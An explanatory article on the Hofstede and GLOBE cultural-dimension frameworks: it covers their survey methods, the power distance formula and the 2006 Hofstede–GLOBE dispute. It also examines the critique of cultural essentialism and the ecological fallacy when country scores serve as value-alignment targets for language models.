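# Hofstede and GLOBE cultural dimensions as targets for AI value alignment, and the critique of cultural essentialism

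## Cultural dimensions, alignment targets and essentialism

A cultural dimension is a scale, such as individualism versus collectivism, on which researchers place whole societies. The two best-known sets of dimensions come from Geert Hofstede (1928–2020), a Dutch social psychologist who began with a survey of IBM employees, and from GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness), a research programme that Robert House founded in 1991. Thousands of studies have used Hofstede's dimensions (Gerlach and Eriksson, *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, 2021). Since 2022 AI researchers have applied both sets to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They use the scores to measure which country's values a model's answers resemble and to move those answers closer to a chosen country's values. Anthropologists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s that such schemes misdescribe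 what a culture is, and their objection now extends to the AI work.

For example, a junior engineer notices during a meeting that a manager has shown the team a wrong figure. Before the meeting resumes after lunch, the engineer asks a chatbot whether to correct the manager in front of everyone.

Suppose the chatbot follows country scores for power distance, the degree to which the less powerful members of a society accept and expect that power is distributed unequally. Denmark scores 18 and Malaysia 100 in the *Country comparison tool* from The Culture Factor, a consultancy formerly called Hofstede Insights. According to the tool's descriptions, Danish employees expect their superiors to consult them, and people speak directly and use first names. In Malaysia, the ideal boss is a "benevolent autocrat" and challenges to leadership are poorly received. The chatbot would therefore tell an engineer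 in Copenhagen to speak up politely when the figure comes back on the screen, and an engineer in Kuala Lumpur to wait, find the manager alone, and perhaps phrase the correction as a question.

Either answer could be sound, but the mistake, manager and meeting were the same both times, and only the country's name changed. The chatbot answered without checking whether the wrong figure could hurt someone, how this manager takes correction, or whether the engineer in Kuala Lumpur works for a Danish firm.

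The survey's questions also differ from the engineer's. One of the four questions on power distance in VSM 2013, the latest version of Hofstede's Values Survey Module, is how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. If many people in a country answer "usually", fear of the boss is common there, but it does not follow that an engineer there ought to keep quiet, or that the respondents think so. GLOBE asks respondents separately whether followers in their society are expected to obey leaders without question and whether they should obey. In GLOBE's *Southern Asia* group, which includes Malaysia, respondents report high power distance in practice but want much less of it. A chatbot that followed this preference instead of the practice might well encourage the Malaysian engineer to speak.

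### Scores, profiles and the two lists

A country score is a society's number on one dimension, computed from the average answers of a sample of its people. A national profile is a country's scores on all the dimensions of one framework. In The Culture Factor's profiles, Denmark and Malaysia score 18 and 100 on power distance, 89 and 27 on individualism, 16 and 50 on masculinity, 23 and 36 on uncertainty avoidance, 59 and 47 on long-term orientation, and 70 and 57 on indulgence. The two countries are 82 points apart on power distance and 62 on individualism, but only 12 or 13 on each of the last three dimensions. A system that followed the whole profile would therefore treat a Dane and a Malaysian very differently on a question about hierarchy, and nearly alike on a question about saving money.

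These numbers have no meaning on their own. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* calls the maps of scores rough "climate maps", concedes that there can be quite a bit of variation within a country, and says that only the worldwide pattern matters. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* offers a second version of the data for researchers who want every score between 0 and 100, with higher scores, such as Malaysia's original 104 for power distance, trimmed to 100. It also repeats a favourite remark of Hofstede's, that "dimensions do not exist" and are a product of the imagination. Scores also change when the index is revised. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the United States dropped noticeably on individualism after one revision, and that several Arab countries received new scores in May 2022. A revision could therefore move a language model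 closer to or further from "American values" even if its answers stayed the same.

The table sets Hofstede's six dimensions beside GLOBE's nine. The wording follows Gerlach and Eriksson for Hofstede and GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study* for GLOBE. The pairing follows eCampusOntario's *The GLOBE Framework*, a teaching text that treats performance orientation and humane orientation as GLOBE's only new dimensions.

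| Hofstede | GLOBE |
|---|---|
| Power distance: how far less powerful people accept and expect unequal power | Power distance: how far the community accepts and endorses authority, power differences and status privileges |
| Individualism (versus collectivism): a preference for a loose society in which people look after themselves and their immediate families | Institutional collectivism: how far institutions encourage and reward collective action and the collective distribution of resources |
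| | In-group collectivism: how far individuals express pride, loyalty and cohesiveness in their families or organisations |
| Masculinity (versus femininity): a preference for achievement, heroism, assertiveness and material rewards; The Culture Factor now calls it "motivation towards achievement and success" | Assertiveness: how assertive, confrontational and aggressive people are with one another |
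| | Gender egalitarianism: how far a collective minimises gender inequality |
| Uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable people feel in uncertain and ambiguous situations | Uncertainty avoidance: how far a society relies on norms, rules and procedures to make the future less unpredictable |
| Long-term orientation: how far a society encourages thrift and modern education as preparation for the future | Future orientation: how far people plan, invest in the future and delay gratification |
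| Indulgence (versus restraint): how freely people may gratify basic drives to enjoy life and have fun | |
| | Performance orientation: how far a collective rewards improvement and excellence |
| | Humane orientation: how far a collective rewards people for being fair, generous, caring and kind |

Dimensions that share a row, or even a name, can measure different things. On Hofstede's site, uncertainty avoidance concerns anxiety about the unknown and has nothing to do with following rules, whereas GLOBE defines it by reliance on rules. Collectivism is harder to compare because GLOBE splits it in two. Denmark, at 89, is among Hofstede's strongly individualist countries, but GLOBE's *Nordic Europe* describes the Scandinavian countries as high on institutional collectivism and low on in-group collectivism. A developer who wants a chatbot to suit Danes would therefore aim for individualism under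 Hofstede's framework, but for collectivism in institutions and individualism in families under GLOBE's.

### Three uses of the scores in AI

An alignment target is a standard for evaluating or training an AI system's behaviour. Country scores can serve as a benchmark for a finished model, an instruction in a prompt, or a training objective.

*Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures models against Hofstede's dimensions. It defines cultural alignment as fitting an AI system to the shared beliefs, values and norms of the group of users who interact with it. The study put the 24 culture questions of VSM 2013 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, computed six scores from the answers with Hofstede's formulas, and checked whether the results ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries in the same order as the human data. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak,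 Hu and colleagues, 2024) used GLOBE's nine dimensions to compare four American models with four Chinese ones, partly by having other language models score open-ended answers. Because such studies measure models without changing them, the immediate harm from a flawed measure is limited to misleading results.

Masoud and colleagues also told a single model to act like a person from each country, so that they could get a separate score for each one. This is cultural prompting, which means instructing a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country. Answering as someone differs from answering for them, because a model can imitate a deferential employee without advising anyone to be deferential. If the instructions give only the country's name, the model relies on what it learned about the culture in training. A developer can also put the dimension scores themselves in the instructions,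 for example by stating that the user's society has a power distance of 100. The effect lasts only while the instruction is in place, and anyone who can edit the instruction can remove it.

A training objective changes the model itself, so the engineer would have no instruction to read or delete. In preference tuning, for example, developers train a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the one marked as preferred. For the engineer's question, one answer might recommend speaking up and the other waiting. A developer aiming at Malaysia's profile would mark the second as preferred. After enough such pairs, the model may tend to recommend deference whenever a user appears to be Malaysian, even on questions that no pair covered.

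### Why developers want such targets

Using cultural dimensions as alignment targets is a response to a real problem. Masoud and colleagues observe that AI systems mostly reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and attribute this to Western-centred training data and to where AI developers come from. Karinshak and colleagues worry about "cultural encapsulation", a counselling term for giving everyone the same broad advice whatever their background. An example would be a chatbot that tells junior engineers everywhere to speak up in meetings.

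To correct a model's cultural bias, though, a developer needs a target, and the Hofstede and GLOBE scores provide one that is easy to obtain. Researchers can download Hofstede's data as a spreadsheet without asking permission; commercial users have to get in touch first. The Culture Factor reports that follow-up studies brought the number of countries to 102. GLOBE surveyed more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies, and Karinshak and colleagues cite that breadth and the framework's record of validation as reasons for choosing it. Because the scores are numbers, a researcher can subtract a model's result from a country's and report the difference as a degree of misalignment. Interviewing people in a hundred countries about what they want from a chatbot would take years and would not produce a single figure.

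The headline number overstates the coverage, since some countries lack scores on some dimensions. Nepal and Fiji, for instance, have no score for long-term orientation or indulgence on The Culture Factor's site. Masoud and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of Hofstede's methods but still choose his framework because they consider it a foundational tool validated in over 70 countries.

### Four claims that make up essentialism

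Cultural essentialism means treating a culture as bounded, shared by all its members, fixed over time and the cause of what they do. Nathan (2015), in *A non-essentialist model of culture*, explicitly accuses Hofstede and GLOBE of essentialism. The political theorist Anne Phillips (2010) divides the term differently in *What's wrong with essentialism?* Her four meanings include attributing a characteristic to everyone in a category and treating as natural something that people may have created socially. When judging AI systems, it helps to consider the four parts of the opening definition separately, since someone can accept one and reject the rest.

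If cultures are bounded, they have clear edges and each person belongs inside one of them. Country scores usually place the edge at the national border. GLOBE sometimes divided countries, taking separate samples from the former East and West Germany and from Black and white South Africans. The Culture Factor gives Malaysia one set of scores, though its entry mentions the country's Malay, Chinese and Indian communities.

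GLOBE's definition of culture begins with "shared motives, values, beliefs, identities", but a country can have a score without its people sharing any of these, because even a divided group has an average. The Culture Factor warns in its entry for Estonia that older people and state organisations are often more hierarchical than the country's score of 40 suggests.

Under GLOBE's definition, members of a culture pass it down the generations, which leaves room for it to change over time. A writer for Rotterdam School of Management criticises the less flexible view that a national culture "is fixed and leads to predictable behaviour".

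Cultural essentialism includes the causal claim that people act as they do because of their culture. Malaysian employees may defer to managers because they value rank or because they fear losing their jobs, and a national average doesn't show which reason applies. The difference matters for an engineer with a secure contract, to whom the second reason hardly applies.

The chatbot's advice in the opening case depends on the first three claims: that the engineer can be assigned to one national culture, that this office resembles the national average, and that the answers behind the score still hold. It doesn't depend on the fourth as long as it only predicts how managers react. A researcher who merely compares a model's average answer with a country's average needs only an accurate and current score, even if Malaysians disagree with one another.

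### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only between group averages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70 in 100 Danish engineers would correct a manager in a meeting, and 40 in 100 Malaysian engineers would. Despite this large difference, a chatbot that assumed every Dane would speak up and every Malaysian would stay silent would be wrong about 30 in 100 of the Danish engineers and 40 in 100 of the Malaysian engineers.

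The fallacy also applies, less obviously, to the relationship between two dimensions. Countries with high power distance, such as Malaysia, tend to have low individualism; France, which scores 68 on power distance and 74 on individualism, is one of the few exceptions. But the Malaysians who most respect rank may not be the least individualist, because a relationship between country averages can disappear or even reverse among the people of a single country.

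This is Brendan McSweeney's central complaint in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), which rejects descriptions of individuals, consumer segments and organisations based on national scores. By this argument, the chatbot's advice would be flawed even if the scores were accurate, because the engineer and the manager are individuals and the scores describe neither of them.

It is less clear how the argument applies to a language model being tested. Hofstede's formulas use the average answers of a sample, and the VSM 2013 manual recommends 50 respondents per country. Masoud and colleagues used the average of five runs of the same model. Those runs might be more like five people or more like one person asked five times. The formulas were not designed for either case.

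## 1967–2001: Hofstede builds country scores from a company survey

In 1965 Hofstede took a job in personnel research at IBM. Between 1967 and 1973 the company collected about 116,000 questionnaires from employees of its national subsidiaries, with questions on pay, working conditions, job security and relations with bosses and colleagues. Gerlach and Eriksson point out that, as Hofstede later conceded, the questionnaire was not written to compare national values. He selected questions for that purpose from the existing survey. IBM had no interest in paying for such research, so he left in 1973 and took the data with him. His 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* scored 40 countries on four dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance.

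### From employees to countries

In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Hofstede recalls that he first compared individuals, as he had learned to do in his psychology training. After a long struggle, he found that the data made much more sense when he compared countries' average answers. Secretaries and engineers gave different answers, but the countries ranked in the same order whether he used the secretaries' answers or the engineers'.

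To see such a pattern, a researcher needs matched samples, which Hofstede defines in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013) as samples that are similar in all measurable respects except nationality. For the 1980 book, he compared employees in the same seven occupational categories across 40 subsidiaries. If he had instead compared engineers in Sweden with factory workers in Brazil, he could not have told whether a difference came from nationality or occupation.

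IBM employees were not typical of their countries. Most were well-paid, highly educated men in office jobs. Hofstede argued that they were untypical in much the same way everywhere, so the differences between country scores would still be accurate even if the scores themselves were too high or too low. Critics later disputed that assumption.

In *Dimensions do not exist*, Hofstede (2002) describes an early check on the IBM results. While on leave from the company, he taught at IMEDE, a business school in Lausanne, and gave 17 questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who had no connection to IBM. Their answers showed the same major country differences. All the managers answered in English, whereas IBM had used translations, so translation could not explain the differences. With only about a dozen managers per country, the check could support the broad pattern but not the exact scores.

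Hofstede also kept only the questions whose country results had stayed stable between the first survey round (1967–1969) and the second (1971–1973). This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it means that the stability of the scores over those years is partly a result of selection, so it is weak evidence that national cultures hardly change.

Some samples were very small. According to Hofstede, only 79 people in seven Arab countries answered in the first round and 62 in the second. He left these countries out of the 1980 book and later combined them into a single "Arabic-speaking region". Masoud and colleagues use the Arab countries as one of three points of comparison in their test of language models, yet the region's original scores come from 141 employees of an American company in about 1970.

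To find the dimensions, Hofstede relied heavily on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together and combines each group into a single scale. He applied it to country averages, so each country counted once, however many of its employees had answered, and the 116,000 questionnaires became a table with 40 rows. He derived individualism and masculinity from employees' ratings of work goals. For power distance and uncertainty avoidance, he chose questions partly on theoretical grounds and then looked for others that varied with them. The four dimensions therefore reflect his judgement as well as the statistics.

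### Why a dimension belongs to countries and not to people

Survey questions, like dimensions, can be correlated across countries without being correlated across people. In an invented example, three employees in each of two countries rate how often they follow instructions without arguing and how often they give instructions without explaining them, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

| | Follows without arguing | Gives without explaining |
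|---|---|---|
| Country 1, manager | 1 | 3 |
| Country 1, supervisor | 2 | 2 |
| Country 1, clerk | 3 | 1 |
| **Country 1, average** | **2** | **2** |
| Country 2, manager | 3 | 5 |
| Country 2, supervisor | 4 | 4 |
| Country 2, clerk | 5 | 3 |
| **Country 2, average** | **4** | **4** |

Inside each country, people who give more orders follow fewer, and the correlation between the two answers is −1, the lowest possible. The country averages rise together, because people at every level in country 2 both give and follow more orders. (Two countries are enough to show the reversal, but a real study needs dozens.) An analyst who pooled all six people would find a correlation of 0.2 and might conclude that the two questions were barely related.

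Adding each person's two answers gives a crude index of hierarchy. Everyone in country 1 scores 4 and everyone in country 2 scores 8. The index separates the countries perfectly, but it would be useless as a personality test because it gives the manager and the clerk in country 1 the same score, although one mostly gives orders and the other mostly follows them.

In the essay for BBVA OpenMind, Hofstede says such reversals occur because people in a society "often supplement each other". Many researchers have ignored the problem. Hofstede cites a 2006 review in which 100 of the 180 studies using his framework had applied the dimensions to individuals.

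A prompt can therefore meaningfully state the power distance of the user's society, whether or not this helps, but the prompt "You are a person with a power distance of 100" is meaningless because no person has such a score.

### Evidence from outside the survey

Hofstede judged dimensions by whether they explained and predicted behaviour. The main evidence he offered was that countries' scores correlated with other facts about them. Hofstede (1994), in *The Business of International Business is Culture*, reports that power distance correlates with income inequality and political violence, individualism with national wealth, and uncertainty avoidance with a legal duty to carry an identity card. By his count, the 1980 book contained some 90 significant and independent correlations, and the second edition in 2001 contained more than 400.

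This makes it hard to dismiss the scores as an accident of one company's staff, but it does not show what causes what. People may become more individualist once they can afford to live apart from their relatives, or individualism may help a country grow rich. In 2002 Hofstede accepted that such a correlation could reflect a cause, an effect, influence in both directions or a hidden third factor. He had been less careful in 1994, when he concluded from a correlation with economic growth that thrift and perseverance had led to East Asia's success. That conclusion comes close to the causal claim in cultural essentialism.

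Hofstede also believed that national values change very slowly, because children learn them before the age of ten from parents who learned them just as early. He traced the high power distance of countries such as France to the central authority of the Roman Empire, though he admitted that such explanations are always speculative. If he was right about the pace of change, a developer can still use a score from about 1970, but that score may describe the grandparents of today's users if values can shift within a generation.

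### Two more dimensions

Western researchers wrote the IBM questionnaire. In the 1980s Michael Bond, a Canadian psychologist working in Hong Kong, gave students in 23 countries a questionnaire written by Chinese scholars instead. The results partly matched Hofstede's but also contained a new dimension, with thrift and perseverance at one end and respect for tradition, fulfilling social obligations and protecting one's "face" at the other. Bond's team called it Confucian dynamism, and Hofstede adopted it as long-term orientation. In Hofstede's 1994 article, Hong Kong scores 96 on it, Japan 80, the United States 29 and Great Britain 25.

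The Chinese questionnaire did not reproduce uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede argued that this was because the dimension concerns the search for truth, which did not seem essential to the Chinese authors, so they asked nothing about it. That is a sweeping claim about Eastern thought, but even if it is wrong, factor analysis can find a dimension only if the questionnaire contains questions that bear on it. Hofstede concluded that even the categories researchers think in are products of culture. A developer who aligns a model with all six dimensions therefore covers only the topics that a few research teams happened to ask about.

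Michael Minkov, a Bulgarian scholar, derived the sixth dimension, indulgence, from questions on happiness, freedom and leisure in the World Values Survey, a series of polls of national populations. In 2010 Hofstede added it to his model and replaced Bond's student scores for long-term orientation with scores from Minkov's analysis, which covered more countries.

For many countries in Hofstede's tables, the six scores therefore describe different groups of people at different times. The first four are based on surveys of IBM staff in about 1970, and the last two on later polls of the general public.

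### How the power distance formula works

Colleagues and students asked Hofstede for his questions even before the 1980 book came out, and he sent them with some hesitation. The Values Survey Module grew out of those requests. It is a short questionnaire that other researchers can add to their own surveys, and new versions followed in 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013. The reliability of the later versions is in dispute, but the arithmetic is simple. VSM 2013 computes the power distance index (PDI) from four questions:

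PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the average answer to question 7 in one country's sample. The other m terms are defined the same way, and C is a constant. The wording below follows Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013).

| Question | Answers | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| 07. In an ideal job, how important is it to be consulted by your boss in decisions involving your work? | 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little or no importance) | People care little about being consulted |
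| 02. In an ideal job, how important is it to have a boss you can respect? | 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little or no importance) | People care a lot about respecting the boss |
| 20. How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss, or students their teacher? | 1 (never) to 5 (always) | Fear is common |
| 23. Should organisations avoid at all cost a structure in which certain subordinates have two bosses? | 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree) | People want a single boss |

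Questions 2 and 23 have minus signs because a low number on them points towards high power distance. Questions 7 and 20 fit the definition of power distance fairly directly. Question 2 fits less directly, since someone who expects to argue with the boss may also want a boss they can respect.

Suppose the averages in one country are 2.5 for question 7, 2.0 for question 2, 3.0 for question 20 and 2.6 for question 23. The first part of the formula gives 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 and the second gives 25 × 0.4 = 10. The score is 27.5 plus C.

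Small changes in the answers have large effects on the score. If the average for question 7 rises from 2.5 to 2.7, the score rises by 35 × 0.2 = 7 points. In a sample of 50, this happens when ten people each move one step, for example from "very important" to "of moderate importance". In Hofstede's 1994 table, 7 points separate Sweden (31) from the Netherlands (38), and 5 points separate Germany (35) from the United States (40). The same shift in question 20 or 23 would move the score by 5 points.

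Translation can easily cause a shift of that size. Hofstede's download page, *VSM 2013*, offers 23 user-contributed translations without quality control. A Thai or Turkish phrase for "very important" that sounds slightly stronger than the English one could change how people answer. The effect would cancel out if it were equal for questions 2 and 7, because the formula subtracts one from the other, but it might not be equal.

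The formula can also give two very different countries the same score. Suppose a second country matches the one above except on two questions. Its average for question 20 is 1.6 instead of 3.0, because most people say subordinates are never or seldom afraid to contradict the boss. Its average for question 7 is 3.5 instead of 2.5, because people care less about being consulted. The first difference removes 35 points and the second adds 35, so both countries score 27.5 plus C. A chatbot given only that score could not recover the answers to question 20, which matter a great deal to the junior engineer.

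### The constant C and matched samples

Without C, the formula's result could in principle lie anywhere from −240 to 240. C depends on the kind of people in the samples, and researchers can choose it to bring their scores into the familiar range of 0 to 100. Within one study they add the same C to every country's score, so it does not affect the differences between countries.

Suppose a researcher surveys nurses in the Netherlands and in a country that has no score yet. The Dutch nurses score 27.5 plus C and the others score 48.5 plus C, a gap of 21 points whatever C is. To put the new country on Hofstede's scale, the researcher can set C at 10.5, which gives the Dutch nurses the published Dutch score of 38 and the new country a score of 59.

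This works only if the samples match. If the researcher had surveyed nurses in the Netherlands and hospital directors in the other country, the 21 points would reflect rank as well as nationality, and no choice of C could separate the two.

Hofstede illustrates the mistake with a study by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who gave an Arabic version of the 1994 questionnaire to 329 students at the University of Sharjah. They were surprised that the students' scores differed from those of IBM's Arab employees. Hofstede replied that similar scores would have surprised him, since the two groups differed in age and occupation and had answered more than thirty years apart. He considered the study's comparison of students from seven Arab societies more or less valid, because those samples matched. In his experience, new studies usually reproduce the differences between his country scores, but not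 the scores themselves.

The rule is sound, but it also makes the published scores hard to challenge, because when a new survey produces different scores, a defender can nearly always find some way in which the samples did not match.

The problem is extreme for language models, because nobody can match a model with IBM technicians of 1970 by age or occupation. Researchers can still compare the order of a model's results for several countries with the order in the human data, as Masoud and colleagues did, as long as only the country's name changes in the instructions. It is much harder to justify subtracting a country's published score from a model's result and calling the difference misalignment, because the difference depends on C, and without a matched human sample there is no good reason to prefer one value of C to another.

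### Organisations differ in practices more than in values

In the 1980s, when "corporate culture" was a fashionable explanation of business success, some readers of *Culture's Consequences* tried to apply its national dimensions to companies. Hofstede and his colleagues ran a separate study of how organisations in the same country differ, and published it in 1990. This work is relevant to AI alignment because a company might want a chatbot that reflects its own values instead of its country's.

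Hofstede and his colleagues studied 20 units from ten organisations, five in Denmark and five in the Netherlands. The units had between 60 and 2,500 people. Interviewers first spoke to nine people in each unit for two to three hours each, and the team used these 180 interviews to write new survey questions. They then surveyed a random sample of about 25 managers, 25 professionals and 25 other employees in each unit. The survey included the old IBM questions on values and the new questions, many of which dealt with daily practices.

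Hofstede had expected the units to differ in their values. Instead, the study found only small differences in values and much larger ones in practices, a term that covers the symbols, heroes and rituals of an organisation. Factor analysis of the practices gave six dimensions, none of them the same as a national one:

- attention to process or to results
- concern for the job or for the employee
- identification with one's profession or with the organisation
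- openness or closedness to newcomers and outsiders
- tight or loose control
- a pragmatic or a rule-bound approach to customers and others outside

On tight control, for example, one would expect a bank to score high and a research laboratory low.

The questionnaire may have contributed to this result. Hofstede had originally selected the IBM questions because they separated countries, while the interviewers wrote the new ones about whatever seemed to separate the units. The sample of organisations was also narrow. *The organizational culture project*, a page on Hofstede's website, warns that both countries are low in power distance and masculinity, that the 20 units do not represent all organisations, and that consultants should use the six dimensions cautiously. The page says the most robust finding was that the organisations had no shared values but did have a shared understanding of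 practices.

If that finding holds more widely, a company that uses VSM 2013 to set a value target is unlikely to get one specific to its organisation. If a Danish bank surveyed its staff and trained a chatbot towards their average scores, the result would probably be close to what a Danish insurer with a similar workforce would get, because answers vary far more with nationality and occupation than with employer. Both results would roughly match the Danish national profile.

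It would do better to describe its practices, such as who may speak to customers, how strictly people keep to deadlines, and what an employee should do after finding an error. A rule that anyone who spots a wrong figure must report it before the meeting ends is far more useful to the junior engineer than an average score. The description needs regular updating, since Hofstede found that managers can change practices with enough attention, while values do not change according to anyone's intentions. Someone also needs to judge the description before it goes into a chatbot, because keeping quiet about mistakes may be one of the practices.

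## From 1991: GLOBE separates how societies are from how managers want them to be

Hofstede's formula for power distance combines questions about how things are, such as how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, with questions about preferences, such as how important being consulted would be in an ideal job. GLOBE asked about the two separately, and the answers often point in opposite directions.

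Robert House first planned GLOBE as a study of leadership and later widened it to culture. Hofstede's work served as its model, but he became one of its sharpest critics. His *What did GLOBE really measure?* (2006) reports that some 170 volunteer researchers surveyed managers in 951 organisations across 62 societies between 1994 and 1997. Unlike IBM, the organisations were local firms, and they worked in food processing, financial services or telecommunications. According to a review of *Culture, Leadership, and Organizations*, the 2004 book that presented the results, the study involved 17,300 middle managers and 735 questions.

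Half the managers answered questions about their society. The other half answered nearly identical questions about their organisation, with changes such as "employees" in place of "students". A society's scores therefore rest on about 140 people on average, all of them managers, so they might include the manager's view but not the junior engineer's. This matters for power distance, because leaders and followers may disagree about how freely followers can speak. At IBM, Hofstede had found large differences between how bosses described their own leadership and how their subordinates described it.

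### Nine dimensions measured twice

For each of its nine dimensions GLOBE computed a practices score, for how respondents say their society is, and a values score, for how they say it should be. That makes 18 societal scales, each with three to five questions answered from 1 to 7. The same managers answered both sets. GLOBE's list of questions includes these pairs:

| Dimension | Practices wording | Values wording |
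|---|---|---|
| Power distance | In this society, power is: concentrated at the top (1) to shared throughout the society (7) | I believe that power should be: concentrated at the top (1) to shared throughout (7) |
| Uncertainty avoidance | This society has rules or laws to cover: almost all situations (1) to very few (7) | Society should have rules or laws to cover: almost all situations (1) to very few (7) |
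| Future orientation | More people live: for the present (1) to for the future (7) | I believe that people should live: for the present (1) to for the future (7) |

On some questions, a high number means less of the dimension. A manager who answers 7 to the question about power is describing low power distance, so researchers have to reverse such answers before averaging them.

The practices and values questions match more closely on some scales than on others. On power distance, four of the five practices questions have a close counterpart among the values questions. On in-group collectivism, the practices questions include one on whether ageing parents live with their children, while the values questions include one on how much pride people should take in belonging to their society. A gap between the two in-group collectivism scores could therefore reflect a difference between family and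 nation as well as one between reality and ideal.

### Societies that report more often want less

The averages below come from *The Differentiating Characteristics of Societal Cultures* (Baniasadi and Dastmalchian, 2014). The last column gives the correlation across societies between practices and values scores, as Hofstede reports from the 2004 book.

| Dimension | Average practices score | Average values score | Correlation |
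|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | 4.16 | 4.62 | −0.62 |
| Institutional collectivism | 4.25 | 4.73 | −0.61 |
| Power distance | 5.17 | 2.75 | −0.43 |
| Future orientation | 3.85 | 5.49 | −0.41 |
| Humane orientation | 4.09 | 5.42 | −0.32 |
| Performance orientation | 4.10 | 5.94 | −0.28 |
| Assertiveness | 4.14 | 3.82 | −0.26 |
| In-group collectivism | 5.13 | 5.66 | 0.21 (not significant) |
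| Gender egalitarianism | 3.37 | 4.51 | 0.32 |

Managers in every society wanted less power distance than they had. The highest values score (3.65) is below the lowest practices score (3.89).

A negative correlation across societies means that those reporting more of something tended to want less of it than other societies did. Uncertainty avoidance has the strongest negative correlation. Danish managers described a society with many rules (5.22) and wanted fewer (3.82), while Iranian managers described one with fewer rules (3.67) and wanted many more (5.36). The score each group wanted was close to the score the other gave its existing society.

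### Competing explanations

GLOBE's researchers had expected values to shape practices, which would normally make the correlations positive. Baniasadi and Dastmalchian report that Mansour Javidan and other team members explained the unexpected result in 2006 by proposing that people who see little planning or few rules around them are dissatisfied and attach more value to what is missing.

That fits Denmark and Iran, but it can't be a general law. Egyptian managers report less gender equality than English managers (country scores of 2.81 and 3.67 in *Appendix 6 Descriptive Statistics GLOBE Cultural Practices*), and they also want less of it (3.18 and 5.17 in *Appendix 7 Descriptive Statistics GLOBE Values*). On this dimension, people who already have more equality seem to want more of it.

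Maseland and van Hoorn drew a more damaging conclusion from the thirst argument in 2009. They held that GLOBE's values questions capture "marginal preferences", meaning how much people want a little more of something given what they already have, rather than their underlying values. Suppose managers in two societies all want a score of 4 on rules, but one society is now at 3 and the other at 5. If the managers reported their ideal, both groups would answer 4. If they reported how much they wanted a change, the first group would answer above 4 and the second below it, although their values are the same. A values score would then show the direction in which people want their society to change, and a developer who treated it as the level they want would overshoot.

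Hofstede blamed the practices questions instead. He argued that few managers know enough other societies to judge how rule-bound or future-oriented their own is, so they compare it with their ideals and describe what they think is wrong with it. He thought gender egalitarianism and in-group collectivism were exceptions because everyone knows firsthand how men and women, or parents and children, live together.

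As evidence, Hofstede pointed out that GLOBE's practices scores for uncertainty avoidance correlate at −0.62 with his index. In the countries he considered most anxious about uncertainty, managers said society did not spell out what it required of citizens. But the managers may have been describing their societies accurately. Hofstede's index concerns anxiety and GLOBE's scale concerns rules, and people who can rely on clear rules may have less to be anxious about.

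Baniasadi and Dastmalchian prefer to explain the gap between a society's values and practices scores by a time lag, in which current values shape later practices. They therefore treat the gap as a measure of the society's potential for change. Their test cases are weak evidence because they already knew the outcome when they chose to compare Middle Eastern and North African countries that had recently seen unrest with stable European ones. A better test would survey the same societies again a generation later.

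### The 2006 exchange

Hofstede's doubts about the wording were part of a broader argument that GLOBE's nine dimensions existed mainly in the researchers' minds. To show this, he ran a factor analysis on GLOBE's 18 scores. He first dropped France, Morocco, Qatar and Taiwan because their frequent outlying results suggested systematic errors. The scores for the remaining 56 societies fell into five groups that together accounted for 75.7% of the variation. He then compared the groups with national wealth and with his own dimensions, using the 48 societies that appeared in both studies (30 for long-term orientation).

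| GLOBE scores that go together | Strongest links outside GLOBE |
|---|---|
| High practices and low values on uncertainty avoidance and future orientation; high practices on performance orientation; low practices on in-group collectivism | National wealth (0.75); Hofstede's power distance (−0.66) |
| High practices and low values on institutional collectivism; high values on assertiveness | Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance (−0.38) |
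| High values on in-group collectivism and performance orientation | Hofstede's long-term orientation (−0.58) |
| High practices and low values on power distance; low practices and high values on humane orientation; high practices on assertiveness | No significant link |
| High practices on gender egalitarianism | Hofstede's individualism (0.40) |

None of Hofstede's dimensions matched the GLOBE dimension that was supposed to be based on it. His power distance, for instance, is linked to the group of GLOBE dimensions dominated by uncertainty avoidance and future orientation, while GLOBE's power distance is in a different group. He concluded that the managers had sorted the questions in their own way, and that the result closely resembled his original model.

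He acknowledged, however, that most of the links were not strong and that masculinity had no significant match. He said masculinity was missing because GLOBE had hardly asked about it, and that North American researchers treat the subject as taboo.

A second analysis, which started from the 78 individual questions, partly supported GLOBE. Twelve of the 18 scales emerged more or less intact, and Hofstede accepted this as confirmation that they were reliable. The other six included both power distance scales. The practices questions on power distance scattered across six factors, which suggests that score would be a poor target.

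The GLOBE team, led by Javidan, replied in the same journal. They called the re-analysis inappropriate and its results incomprehensible, and they denied that their values questions were too abstract. They said the charge about researchers' minds showed ignorance of the standard methods for making scales reliable and valid. Hofstede had also argued that nine dimensions measured twice were too many for anyone to use, citing the psychologist George Miller's limit of about seven categories. The team answered that Miller had been writing about short-term memory.

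They had good reason to question Hofstede's statistics, because an analysis of 78 questions in 56 societies has more variables than cases, which makes it easy to find chance patterns. Hofstede anticipated this objection and said that the relevant number was the 15,000 or more people behind the averages. A large sample of people makes each average more precise but doesn't increase the number of societies in the analysis.

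Reliability doesn't settle the dispute over meaning, however. It shows that the answers to a scale's questions vary together, which could happen even if managers everywhere understood the questions differently from the people who wrote them. Hofstede reasonably wondered what a manager in a local food company made of a question about whether the economic system serves individual or collective interests, and factor analysis can't show how that manager understood it.

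The GLOBE team also rejected Hofstede's view that national and organisational culture are different kinds of thing. In most cases, GLOBE's scores for organisations closely followed those for their societies. The disagreement may come from the questions, since GLOBE reused its broad questions about society to study organisations, while Hofstede's study of organisations had asked about daily practices.

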